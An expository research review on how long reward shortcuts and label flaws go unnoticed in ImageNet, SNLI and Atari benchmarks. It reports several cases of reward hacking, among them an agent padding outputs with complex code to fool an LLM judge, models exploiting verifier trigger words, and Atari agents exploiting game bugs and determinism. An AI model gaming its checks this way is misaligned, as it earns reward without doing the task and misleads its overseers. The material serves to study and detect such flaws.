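# How long reward shortcuts survive undetected in heavily studied training environments

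## What a reward shortcut is and how its survival is measured

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The program's current way of choosing what to do is its policy, and the environment is everything the policy acts on, such as an Atari game, a simulated robot with the physics that moves it, or a folder of source code and a terminal. The method became well known through its use in games and robotics, and developers of large language models now rely on it too. Barber and Denain report in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI that these developers train on mathematics, programming and, increasingly, office work such as filing expense reports.

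Suppose the prompt is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The environment is a folder with an empty file and a way to run code. After the policy writes its function, a test program runs it on five lists and compares the results with five stored answers. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if all five match and 0 otherwise. The test program is the verifier, the general term for any program, test suite or model that decides whether an attempt earns reward.

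A benchmark is also a set of tasks with automatic grading, but people use its scores to measure and compare systems. The same environment can be used for both training and benchmarking. An employee of a company that builds environments told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarking by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

### Flaws, regularities and policies that use them

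The designers of the median task want functions that compute medians, but their verifier rewards functions that match five stored answers. A function can do one without the other in several ways.

A specification flaw is a mistake in the labels, reward, simulator or grader that makes the score differ from what the designers meant to measure. Suppose a task asks for a function that computes the median, and a test program compares its output with stored answers. If the stored answer for 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 3 instead of 2.5, the task contains a label error, and a correct function fails. If the answers are right but the test program passes every run that ends without an error message, the reward is faulty, and a function that quits before the first comparison earns full reward. In a robotics task, a similar fault may be in the simulator.

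Tests can share an accidental regularity even when each one is correct. Suppose all five lists happen to have an odd length and already be in ascending order. A function that returns the middle item without sorting passes every test but fails on most other lists. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes such shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks" but do not carry over to harder conditions.

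Quitting early and returning the middle item are both reward shortcuts, behaviours that earn a high score without doing the intended task. They are available from the day the designers publish the task, whether or not any policy finds them. Reward hacking occurs when a trained system uses a shortcut, regardless of what the system understood about the rules. NIST, the US government's standards institute, similarly counts a solution to an evaluation as cheating when it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model's intent was.

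The distinction between an available shortcut and a used one has a mathematical form. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the reward a designer writes down (the proxy) with the reward the designer truly cares about. Write J for the total reward a policy can expect. The pair of rewards is hackable if two policies π and π′ exist such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

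Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. They prove that when every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable in this sense unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. Almost any real environment is therefore formally hackable, so it is more useful to count particular flaws, which can be located in the code or data and can sometimes be dated.

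### Which errors raise reward

A verifier can reject a correct attempt (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that their structure matters more than their rate. If the errors strike at random, with false-positive rate ρ⁺ and false-negative rate ρ⁻, the gap in expected reward between a right and a wrong answer shrinks from 1 to

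J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

(This J is different from the expected reward above.) With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the gap is 0.7, so the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction. In one experiment in the survey, researchers inverted the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. A different model collapsed at 30%, so this tolerance is unreliable.

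Most label errors distort the score and slow training, but they reward a policy for wrong work only when the wrong stored answer is one it already tends to give. False negatives can still change behaviour. When researchers built a verifier that rejected correct answers written in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

Faults that a policy can trigger at will are more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it but still did mostly sound arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under clean training. When the word was "python", the model drifted into writing imitation program output ending in an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell below 1%. The error rate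 at the start of training did not predict the damage, and accuracy could collapse even when the policy almost never produced the trigger at first. However, the model did not learn to use a trigger that was rewarded only half the time.

A flaw can also raise reward without the model learning to exploit it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps on 250 short Python tasks. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and others used a replacement set with about a hundred per task. The original tests inflated training reward by 8.37 points, but the two groups finished only 0.20 points apart on tasks outside the training set. Wrong programs earned about the same share of the reward throughout training, and the models already wrote the same wrong programs before training. Longer runs or larger models might give different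 results, but a flaw like this has a good chance of surviving because training on it produces no odd behaviour for anyone to notice.

### The four dates of a flaw

*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes the full course of one reward shortcut. During training experiments, an agent learned to fill its outputs with strings of increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model serving as judge and caused it to pass the work. The researchers noticed, added a check on the style of the output, and saw no further hacking.

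The history of a reward shortcut has four dates: when the flaw was introduced, when a learner first exploited it, when it was first reported, and when a fix was released. Detection latency is the time from the flaw's introduction to the first public or logged report. Repair lag is the time from that report to the released fix. Neither measure uses the date of first exploitation, which may not exist because people also find flaws by reading code.

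Software security researchers have dated the same events for decades, and their figures show why the time before discovery and the time from discovery to repair need separate names. According to *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report from the code-hosting company GitHub, a vulnerability typically goes undetected for 218 weeks and then takes 4.4 weeks to fix. GitHub warns that its method probably overstates the longer figure, but even a quarter of that figure would be far longer than the repair time.

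The measured survival time can vary a good deal with the choice of dates. In a hypothetical case, a programmer writes the faulty test program for the median task in March 2018 and publishes it that September. In June 2020 a policy in a university's training run begins quitting early, and nobody reads the logs. A user reports the fault on the public issue tracker in March 2022, a paper describes it in December 2022, and a corrected version comes out in May 2023.

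| Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | Issue report | 48 months |
| Public release | Issue report (detection latency) | 42 months |
| Public release | Paper | 51 months |
| First exploitation | Issue report | 21 months |
| Issue report | Corrected version (repair lag) | 14 months |
| Paper | Corrected version | 5 months |

Someone who knows only the paper will overestimate the time to detection by nine months and underestimate the time to repair by the same amount. Differences between real studies are larger. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated how long flaws had stayed in 11 open-source projects. The average was about four years, ranging from about two for the Chromium browser to about seven for the encryption library OpenSSL. An earlier study calculated only lower bounds on the same quantity, and its figures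 differ from these by an order of magnitude.

It makes sense to count a benchmark flaw's survival time from the benchmark's public release, because outsiders cannot use or inspect the benchmark before then. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of cryptographic libraries, counts from the release of the first affected version for much the same reason. If a later update introduces the flaw, the count starts at that update.

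First exploitation is the hardest of the four dates to recover. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected exploitation dates for 3,756 software vulnerabilities and found that for 2,401 of them the earliest recorded date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw. The attacks had begun earlier, often by years. They also cite a study of 18 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. A reward shortcut can go unnoticed in the same way when nobody reads the training logs. To deal with missing dates, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy give every interval exactly one start and one end. If the exploitation date is missing, they don't compute the interval from exploitation to patch. If only the patch date is missing, they end the interval on the day of the calculation and mark it as ongoing.

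### Calendar time and exposure

Exposure is how much use or scrutiny an environment has had, and it can be counted in years, papers, training runs or audits. Years are the easiest to count but the least informative, because an environment may have been heavily studied or barely used in that time. In *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study of the OpenBSD operating system, Ozment and Schechter point out that the rate at which vulnerabilities are discovered depends on the effort and skill of the people looking, and that vulnerability reports record neither. Other researchers have tried to measure effort by market share or the total months of use by all users. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that when reports become rare, the cause may be that fewer people are looking.

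The number of training runs in an environment is a weak measure of how much scrutiny it has received. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a result that bears on this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning training on automatic checks). Suppose the same verifier is used in two cases, and every answer it accepts is correct in the first but some are wrong in the second. The verifier gives identical rewards in both, so training takes the same course and leaves statistically identical logs. Any alarm that uses only those logs will therefore go off equally often in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires information from outside the verifier, such as a person's check of some of the accepted answers.

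A thousand runs in which researchers watch only the reward curve may involve less scrutiny than an afternoon spent reading the programs that passed. Runs still help indirectly, because each one gives a policy another chance to find a shortcut, and some shortcuts look strange enough on screen that somebody investigates.

### Why old public benchmarks, and what to ask of them

The most commercially important environments are hard to study this way because they are mostly private. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers, describe the market as "largely behind closed doors". Buyers pay roughly four to five times as much for exclusive rights to an environment, and some developers build their own partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Outsiders cannot see when a flaw entered such an environment or when someone caught it.

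A public benchmark's repository shows when each version came out and what changed, its issue tracker dates complaints, and the papers that use it give a rough count of its users. These records are incomplete, because researchers have mostly shared stories of unexpected AI behavior as anecdotes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems behaving in ways their makers had not expected, 16 of them newly documented. The first report on record may therefore come years after someone first noticed a flaw, which makes measured latencies too long, and flaws that people noticed but never wrote down are not counted.

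With a trail of this kind, the question takes a form that one can check: of the flaws present in an environment on its release, what share is still unreported after a given amount of use? If N flaws were present at release and people have reported D(x) of them by exposure x, the share is

S(x) = 1 − D(x)/N.

Ozment and Schechter made this kind of calculation for OpenBSD. They started with version 2.3, released in May 1998, and tracked the discovery of flaws already in it over seven and a half years. They counted 87. By their release-by-release counts, 51 had been found after about three years, and the other 36 (41%) took longer. One was found about seven years after the release. They also had to decide what counts as one flaw, as anyone counting faults in a benchmark must, and they merged closely related flaws found within a few days of each other.

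The 41% is a minimum, because any flaws still unfound at the end of 2005 should be added to both the 36 and the 87. D(x) can be counted from the record, but N always has to be estimated from something else, such as the hazard rate (the chance per unit of exposure that someone finds a flaw still hidden) or the overlap between independent searches.

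## Errors and shortcuts in ImageNet and SNLI

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet had more than 76,000 citations on Google Scholar by November 2024. With so many researchers familiar with the dataset, its flaws ought to have had a good chance of being found early.

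Most of this work uses ImageNet-1k, a selection of 1,000 classes released in 2012 for an annual competition, so its detection latencies start in that year. It has over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation set.

### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each class, the makers collected pictures from the web and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to check them. A worker saw a picture, the definition of one class and a link to Wikipedia, and answered whether the object was there, without ever choosing between classes.

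Asking about one class at a time made the job manageable, since nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, but a "yes" to one class does not rule out a "yes" to another. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a feather boa labeled "quill" and a school bus labeled "passenger car". Each label looks plausible until someone sees the alternative. Other pictures show many things at once. Kisel and colleagues found one in the class "computer mouse" that also contains objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a printer and a desk.

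Some classes are also nearly identical. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but ImageNet's "sunglass" class shows ordinary sunglasses, which also have their own class.

The scoring program compares the classifier's answer with the single stored label, so "keyboard" is marked wrong if the label is "mouse". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' own account of the competition, explains that the size of the dataset allowed only one label per picture and acknowledges "potential ambiguity during evaluation". To allow for this, the competition gave each entry five guesses per picture. Researchers later preferred top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures on which the first guess matches the label, which makes no such allowance.

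### Re-labelling the validation set

The first checks covered small parts of ImageNet. In 2015 a group working with bird experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology estimated that at least 4% of the bird pictures had the wrong label. In 2017 another group reviewed 400 errors made by one classifier and found that many were due to problems with the labels.

Beyer and colleagues re-examined the whole ImageNet validation set in June 2020. They began with 19 classifiers and narrowed these to six, whose combined proposals included 97% of the labels that experts had given to 256 trial pictures. If all six agreed with the stored label, the researchers kept it without human review. Five crowd workers judged the candidate labels for each of the remaining 24,889 pictures, with up to eight candidates shown side by side, and a statistical model combined their answers according to each worker's reliability.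 The new set has 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 pictures, which had no labels left.

Earlier studies had found noise in the labels but had not examined how it affected comparisons between models. Beyer and colleagues found that each additional point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of the classifiers they tested, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half. Several of the best classifiers also matched the new labels more often than the original labels did.

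The class "desktop computer" helps explain the smaller gains. Most pictures of desktop computers also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are also ImageNet classes. A classifier that recognised everything and picked at random among the correct labels would match the stored label 29.9% of the time, but two of the best classifiers matched it 71.1% of the time. They had learned which of several correct labels the labelling procedure tends to store, which raised their scores without making them better at recognising objects. Part of the gap may be legitimate, because a photograph that turns up in a search for desktop computers probably has one as its main subject. VGG16, a network from 2014, already reached 60.0%, so classifiers had been using this regularity for about six years before anyone measured it.

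ImageNet remained useful despite its labelling bias. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) sorted the errors of 962 classifiers by type. As accuracy rose, the number of correct answers counted as errors because the labels omitted them first grew and then shrank. The paper attributes the decline to classifiers learning the labelling bias. But classifiers with higher top-1 accuracy also had a smaller share of errors that were severe.

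In 2021 Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller published a count of labels that were wrong in the ordinary sense, which Beyer and colleagues had lacked. Their paper, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, covers ImageNet and nine other datasets of images, text and sound. Their method, confident learning, uses a trained classifier's probabilities to estimate how often items of one class are labeled as another, then flags the items whose labels conflict most strongly with the classifier's predictions. It flagged 5,440 ImageNet pictures. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each, and the researchers counted an error if fewer than three agreed with the stored label. They found 2,916 errors, or 5.83% of the validation set. For 1,428 of these, a majority of the workers agreed on a specific replacement.

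The average error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%. Rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. The rates are minimums for datasets where the workers looked only at flagged items.

Northcutt and colleagues also found that the errors follow patterns. On the pictures with a clear replacement label, the classifiers that scored highest against the wrong labels scored lowest against the corrected ones. Classifiers could not have learned purely random errors, so they must have picked up the same mistakes from the training set. Across the whole benchmark, however, correcting the labels left the ranking of classifiers largely unchanged.

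By 2022 the best classifiers were making so few apparent mistakes that people could check them all. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier with three billion parameters on 20,000 validation pictures that an earlier group of experts had re-labelled, allowing more than one correct label per picture. The classifier made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewers decided that in 298 of these (44%) the classifier's answer was correct, the case was unclear or the label was faulty. In one case the classifier had answered "taxi" for a plain yellow car. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that the classifier was right.

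The earlier re-labelling missed such cases because people judged only answers that some classifier had already proposed. The new classifier gave an answer that no earlier one had given for 221 of the 676 pictures, and in 140 of these cases the answer was right or the stored label was wrong. A second classifier gave 198 further new answers, and 92 of them were correct or concerned pictures with problematic labels.

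All three studies let classifiers choose which pictures people would look at. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody reviews a picture if every classifier reproduces its wrong label. The errors that classifiers learn best are therefore the most likely to survive this search. Luccioni and Rolnick avoided the problem in *Bugs in the Data* (2022) by asking ecologists to examine the 269 classes of wild animals. More than 12% of the pictures had the wrong label, and in some classes more than 90% did. The overall rate is about twice what Northcutt and colleagues found for the whole validation set. Animals are harder to label than most objects, but the workers on Mechanical Turk were also less able than ecologists to notice such errors.

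Kisel and colleagues compared the earlier studies with one another in December 2024. More than one study had reviewed 57.2% of the validation pictures, but their labels agreed for only 33% of the whole set. The group then hired an expert to re-label four classes of weasel-like animals:

| Class | Validation pictures with a correct label |
|---|---|
| Mink | 68% |
| Weasel | 44% |
| Polecat | 32% |
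| Black-footed ferret | 2% |

Only one of the 50 pictures labeled "black-footed ferret" shows that species, and most of the others show domestic ferrets. Kisel and colleagues conclude that crowd workers tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them cannot remove these errors.

Some faults in ImageNet can't be found by checking one label at a time. The "canoe" class consists mainly of canoes in the training set but entirely of kayaks in the validation set. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation pictures show the same building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training set. A classifier could score 68% on the class just by memorising this building, a reward shortcut that had been available for 12 years when it was reported.

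Papers had reported since 2017 that some ImageNet validation pictures also appear in the training set. Vasudevan and colleagues counted 797 of them and noticed that every one has a different label in the two sets, so memorising the training label produces a wrong answer, whereas duplicates would normally let a classifier score well by memory. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 26.9% on these pictures, and 40.2% after the researchers removed the training copies and retrained it. Kisel and colleagues also found 29 pairs of identical pictures within the validation set, again with conflicting labels, and 5,836 training pictures with at least one exact copy elsewhere in the training set.

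### The watermark on the cardboard boxes

Many training pictures in the class "carton" (cardboard boxes) have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the characters name box factories or people to contact there. A classifier can reduce its training error by detecting the characters and ignoring the box. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

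The primary source for the discovery is a paper by Anders and colleagues, published in *Information Fusion* in 2022 after a preprint in December 2019. They used a method that computes which parts of a picture influenced each decision and then groups decisions with similar patterns. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how this method exposed the watermark strategy in a copy of VGG16 that anyone could download from the repository of PyTorch, a popular programming library. The detection latency is a little over seven years if the preprint counts as the first report and nearly ten if the journal article does.

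The finding spread slowly, and Li and colleagues presented the watermark as their own discovery about three years after the preprint, but they measured its effect much more thoroughly. When they laid a transparent watermark over every validation picture, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the classifiers they tested lost an average of 10.7 points. ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures of real cartons rose by 40 points, because the model used the watermark as a cue for cartons.

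Their figures also suggest why the shortcut survived so long. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has the watermark, so it helped classifiers in training but did not raise the published score. ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the validation cartons. That low figure could have prompted an investigation, but cartons are one class in a thousand, so it barely affected the average. Better data collection elsewhere did not remove the problem. Versions of CLIP, a system trained on pictures and captions from the web, still recognised cartons 12 to 16 percentage points more often with the watermark than without it. At least one large web collection used to train them contains similar watermarked boxes.

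The first reports also understated how far the shortcut reached. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) stamped random seven-character strings on 998 pictures and ran them through 20 popular networks. Latin letters mostly raised the scores of classes where text belongs, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters raised the scores of classes that have nothing to do with writing, including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In one network, GoogLeNet, as many as 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to them. More systematic searches for irrelevant cues in ImageNet followed, including *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023).

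### SNLI and the missing sentence

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, contains about 570,000 sentence pairs and was released by Bowman and colleagues in 2015. A system reads both sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. Crowd workers produced the pairs by reading the caption of a photograph and writing one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

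In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (March 2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentence of each SNLI pair. The intended task is to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, which requires reading both. The classifier still labeled 67% of the test pairs correctly, compared with about 34% for always choosing the most common label. That May, Poliak and colleagues independently reached 69% with a similar test.

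The cue came from the workers' habits. A worker who needs a false sentence about a busy person can write that the person is sleeping or that nobody is there, so "sleeping" and "nobody" became signs of a false sentence. The easiest way to write a true sentence is to make the caption vaguer, so words such as "outdoors" and "animal" became signs of a true one.

The one-sentence classifier's 67% accuracy does not show whether systems given both sentences ignored the first one. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues evaluated three strong systems on only the pairs that the one-sentence classifier had got wrong. The systems' accuracy fell from around 86% on the full test set to around 71% on these pairs. The drop suggests that the systems relied on the cue to some extent, although some of it would occur without any shortcut, because pairs that one classifier gets wrong are likely to be harder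 for others.

The SNLI shortcut went undetected for about two and a half years, although anyone could have exposed it in an afternoon by deleting the first sentence of each pair and training a basic classifier. SNLI had many users from the start, but they were mostly trying to raise the score. Unlike the watermark, the shortcut could be found without special tools once someone thought to check whether the task could be done with half of the question missing.

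### How far label errors resemble a faulty verifier

A stored label acts as a verifier for one picture. A wrong label rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one, as a faulty test suite can do with computer programs. For example, one validation picture shows a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly, but its label is "bee", so a classifier scores a point for answering "bee" and not for answering "fly".

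Wrong labels resemble faulty verifiers less closely in training. An image classifier receives the label of every training picture, so each wrong label pushes it towards a wrong answer, even one it would never have given itself. A policy in reinforcement learning has to produce a wrong answer before a faulty verifier can reward that answer. Errors in the validation labels do not train the classifier, although they can influence which classifier people keep.

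A single label error, such as the bee-fly's, also helps a classifier on only one item. By contrast, the function in the median task that quits before the first comparison passes on every run, and the same trick may work on many other tasks. The preference for "desktop computer" over "monitor", the watermark and the telltale words in SNLI are closer to reward hacking, because one learned rule applies to many items.

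Label errors are also easier to notice than the watermark shortcut. With an error rate of 5.83%, someone who looks at 50 random validation pictures has a 95% chance (1 − 0.9417⁵⁰) of seeing at least one wrong label, though they may not recognise it. Someone who looks at 50 random training pictures has only about a 5% chance of seeing a carton at all, and would need to see several to suspect the watermark. Early users almost certainly knew that ImageNet contained some errors, but nobody counted them across the whole validation set until Northcutt and colleagues did so in 2021.

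The dates of first report and first measurement therefore need separate columns:

| Flaw | Release | First known report | First broad measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label for several objects | 2012 | 2014, in the competition's own paper | 2020, Beyer and colleagues |
| Wrong labels | 2012 | 2015, for birds | 2021, Northcutt and colleagues |
| Watermark on cartons | 2012 | 2019, in a preprint | 2023, Li and colleagues |
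| SNLI answers guessable from one sentence | 2015 | 2018 | 2018 |

For estimating survival times, the 2,916 wrong labels are better treated as one flaw in the labelling procedure, first reported no later than 2015. Each label can be corrected on its own, but a single study reported them all, and many have the same cause, a worker who saw only one class and did not know the animal. Counting them separately would add thousands of entries with the same date, which would far outnumber the few shortcuts in the record.

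## Shortcuts in the Arcade Learning Environment

An agent learning a video game, unlike an image classifier, can learn a shortcut only if it reaches one during play. The best-known collection of such games is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, released in July 2012 and published in a journal the following year.

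The ALE runs Atari 2600 games in Stella, a program that imitates the 1977 home console on a modern computer. The agent receives the screen image and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward is usually the change in the game's score since the previous frame. Bellemare and colleagues wanted games written by others so that researchers could not design tasks to suit their own methods. The scoring rules therefore came from programmers writing for human players.

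*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare et al., 2017) reports that hundreds of papers had used the ALE by 2017. A standard training run had grown to 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reproduces a count showing that researchers used the ALE more than the next eight benchmarks combined.

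The paper that introduced the ALE already described one shortcut. In Tennis, an agent can avoid losing points by never serving, which makes the game go on forever. The designers added an option to end a game after a fixed number of frames, which stopped the endless games but left the incentive not to serve. In their own tests, doing nothing scored better than any of the learning agents in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape.

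That shortcut may still have been raising scores 12 years later. Researchers often convert game scores to a scale on which random play earns 0 and a human earns 100:

normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random).

Delfosse and colleagues list Tennis scores of −23.8 for random play and −8.3 for a human. One of their agents averaged exactly 0.0 with no variation, which converts to 154 on a scale where random play is 0 and the human is 100. They don't explain how it got this score, but an agent that never served would get the same one.

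### Memorised games

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. In almost every ALE game, the same joystick movements from the same start produce the same result, and at first every game began in the same state. An agent could therefore score well by replaying a fixed list of moves without looking at the screen. The emulator was copying the console correctly, so this was an accidental regularity rather than a programming error. Human players could hardly have exploited it, because they cannot repeat thousands of moves to within a sixtieth of a second.

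Two groups showed in 2015 that agents could exploit the ALE's lack of randomness. One group, which included the ALE's designers, wrote a program called the Brute to do this. The Brute stores every sequence of moves it has tried and the points each one earned. Because the same moves always produce the same result, it needs to try a sequence only once to know its score. It replays its best sequence so far, occasionally makes a random move, and keeps the change if the score improves. In the 2015 test, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

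Machado and colleagues then made the environment unpredictable with what they call sticky actions. At each frame there is a 25% chance that the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. They compared the Brute with DQN, the neural network that had made the ALE famous in 2015 by learning many of its games from the screen alone:

| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original | DQN, sticky actions |
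|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

A new action starts a third of a frame late on average, which has little effect on an agent that can adjust to what is on the screen. But a memorised sequence with 20 changes of action has only a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of running exactly on time.

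Researchers had already tried weaker remedies. The DQN team started each test game with a random number of idle frames, though these have no effect in Freeway. Others started from positions that human players had reached. Machado and colleagues point out that the game remains fully predictable after either kind of start, so methods like the Brute still do well.

DQN's scores in these five games fell little under sticky actions, so they can't have depended much on memorised action sequences. For years, every agent trained on the ALE could have exploited this shortcut, but a program built to do so gained far more from it than the usual learning method did.

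Pong gave some evidence that ordinary agents could also learn to depend on predictable play. Each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and a game ends at 21 points. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, examined an agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high.

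They then blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's output changed, producing a saliency map that shows which areas affect the decision. While the agent was setting up its winning shot, its decisions depended on its own paddle and hardly at all on anything else, including the ball. After it hit the shot, the map centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that worked because the ball and the opponent moved predictably.

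One weakness of the test is that it blurred only the current frame, while this network had a memory of earlier ones. The agent may have already worked out the ball's path and no longer needed to see the ball. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, 2019) describes a Pong agent that better fits the explanation of Greydanus and colleagues. The agent won every game 21 to 0. After the opening round, it won every point the same way, with a single high shot that bounced off the wall and past the opponent, and then retreated to the bottom right corner.

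### The bug in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each one, and advances to the next level when all of them have changed. Enemies chase the player, who normally loses a life by hopping off the edge. *Back to Basics*, published by Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter in February 2018, made the game the ALE's best-known case of reward hacking.

They were testing a training method from the 1970s called an evolution strategy. Their program makes 798 copies of a network, adds random noise to the 1.7 million numbers that determine each copy's behaviour, and has each copy play one game. A weighted average of the 50 best copies becomes the next network, and the process repeats. They trained on eight Atari games, with three runs for each game, and each run took ten hours on 400 processors.

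One Q\*bert agent finished the first level and then began jumping from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level. The cubes started to blink, and the agent's score rose to nearly a million before the time limit. This happened in only 8 of its 30 test games, which all used the same network and differed only in the idle moves at the start. The three runs had average scores of 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137, so apparently only one had found the bug.

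Another agent found a different loop. It waited for an enemy to come close and then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues first thought that the agent lost a life each time and earned enough points to win it back. They corrected this in the version of their paper published in July 2018. Because of a bug that was already known, the game fails to count the jump as a lost life.

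*Back to Basics* is often read as evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning would have missed the blinking cubes. It doesn't claim this outright, but it gives several reasons why the two approaches find different things:

- Reinforcement learning programs for Atari often cut every reward to −1, 0 or 1, which hides the difference between a small gain and a huge one. The evolution strategy used the full score.
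- Most of them also give less weight to points that come later, and the bug pays out only after the agent has completed a whole level. An evolution strategy compares total scores at the end of the game.
- Random changes to a whole network can lead separate runs to very different ways of playing.

These reasons are plausible, but the experiment did not test them, because it included no reinforcement learning runs for comparison. Machado and colleagues had already mentioned in 2017 that an agent can exploit a bug in Q\*bert with a perfectly timed sequence of actions, crediting a private communication from the researcher Ziyu Wang. They don't describe the bug, so it may have been one of these two or a different one.

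News of the blinking cubes raised the question of whether the fault was in the game or in the emulator that the ALE uses to run it. An error in the emulator would be a fault in the researchers' own simulator. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* quoted Warren Davis, who had worked on the original arcade machine. He did not know the Atari version's code, but he doubted that the arcade version would behave this way.

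Within a month, players had shown that the bug was in the game itself, not the emulator. In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) started on AtariAge, a forum for fans of old consoles, one member tried the trick, failed, and suspected the emulator, Stella. Another pointed out that the ALE used an old version of it. By early April, a third had reproduced the bug on a real console and posted a video. To trigger it, the player has to follow the agent's route through the first level, pause for a split second when it ends, and then move along the bottom two rows. The July version of *Back to Basics* also reports that the bug works on the original console.

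The same thread contradicts the BBC's report that no human player was believed to have found these tricks. One member remembered triggering the blinking cubes years before by tugging at the joystick while the end-of-level bonus was running, but had usually died before learning what the bug was good for and never noticed the extra points. The same member described the enemy's fatal jump as a trick that works every time. Players had therefore noticed both flaws, but the researchers who used Q\*bert as a benchmark had no easy way to learn of them.

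### Reading the opponent's paddle in Pong

The computer opponent in Pong moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by tracking the opponent's and mostly ignore the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

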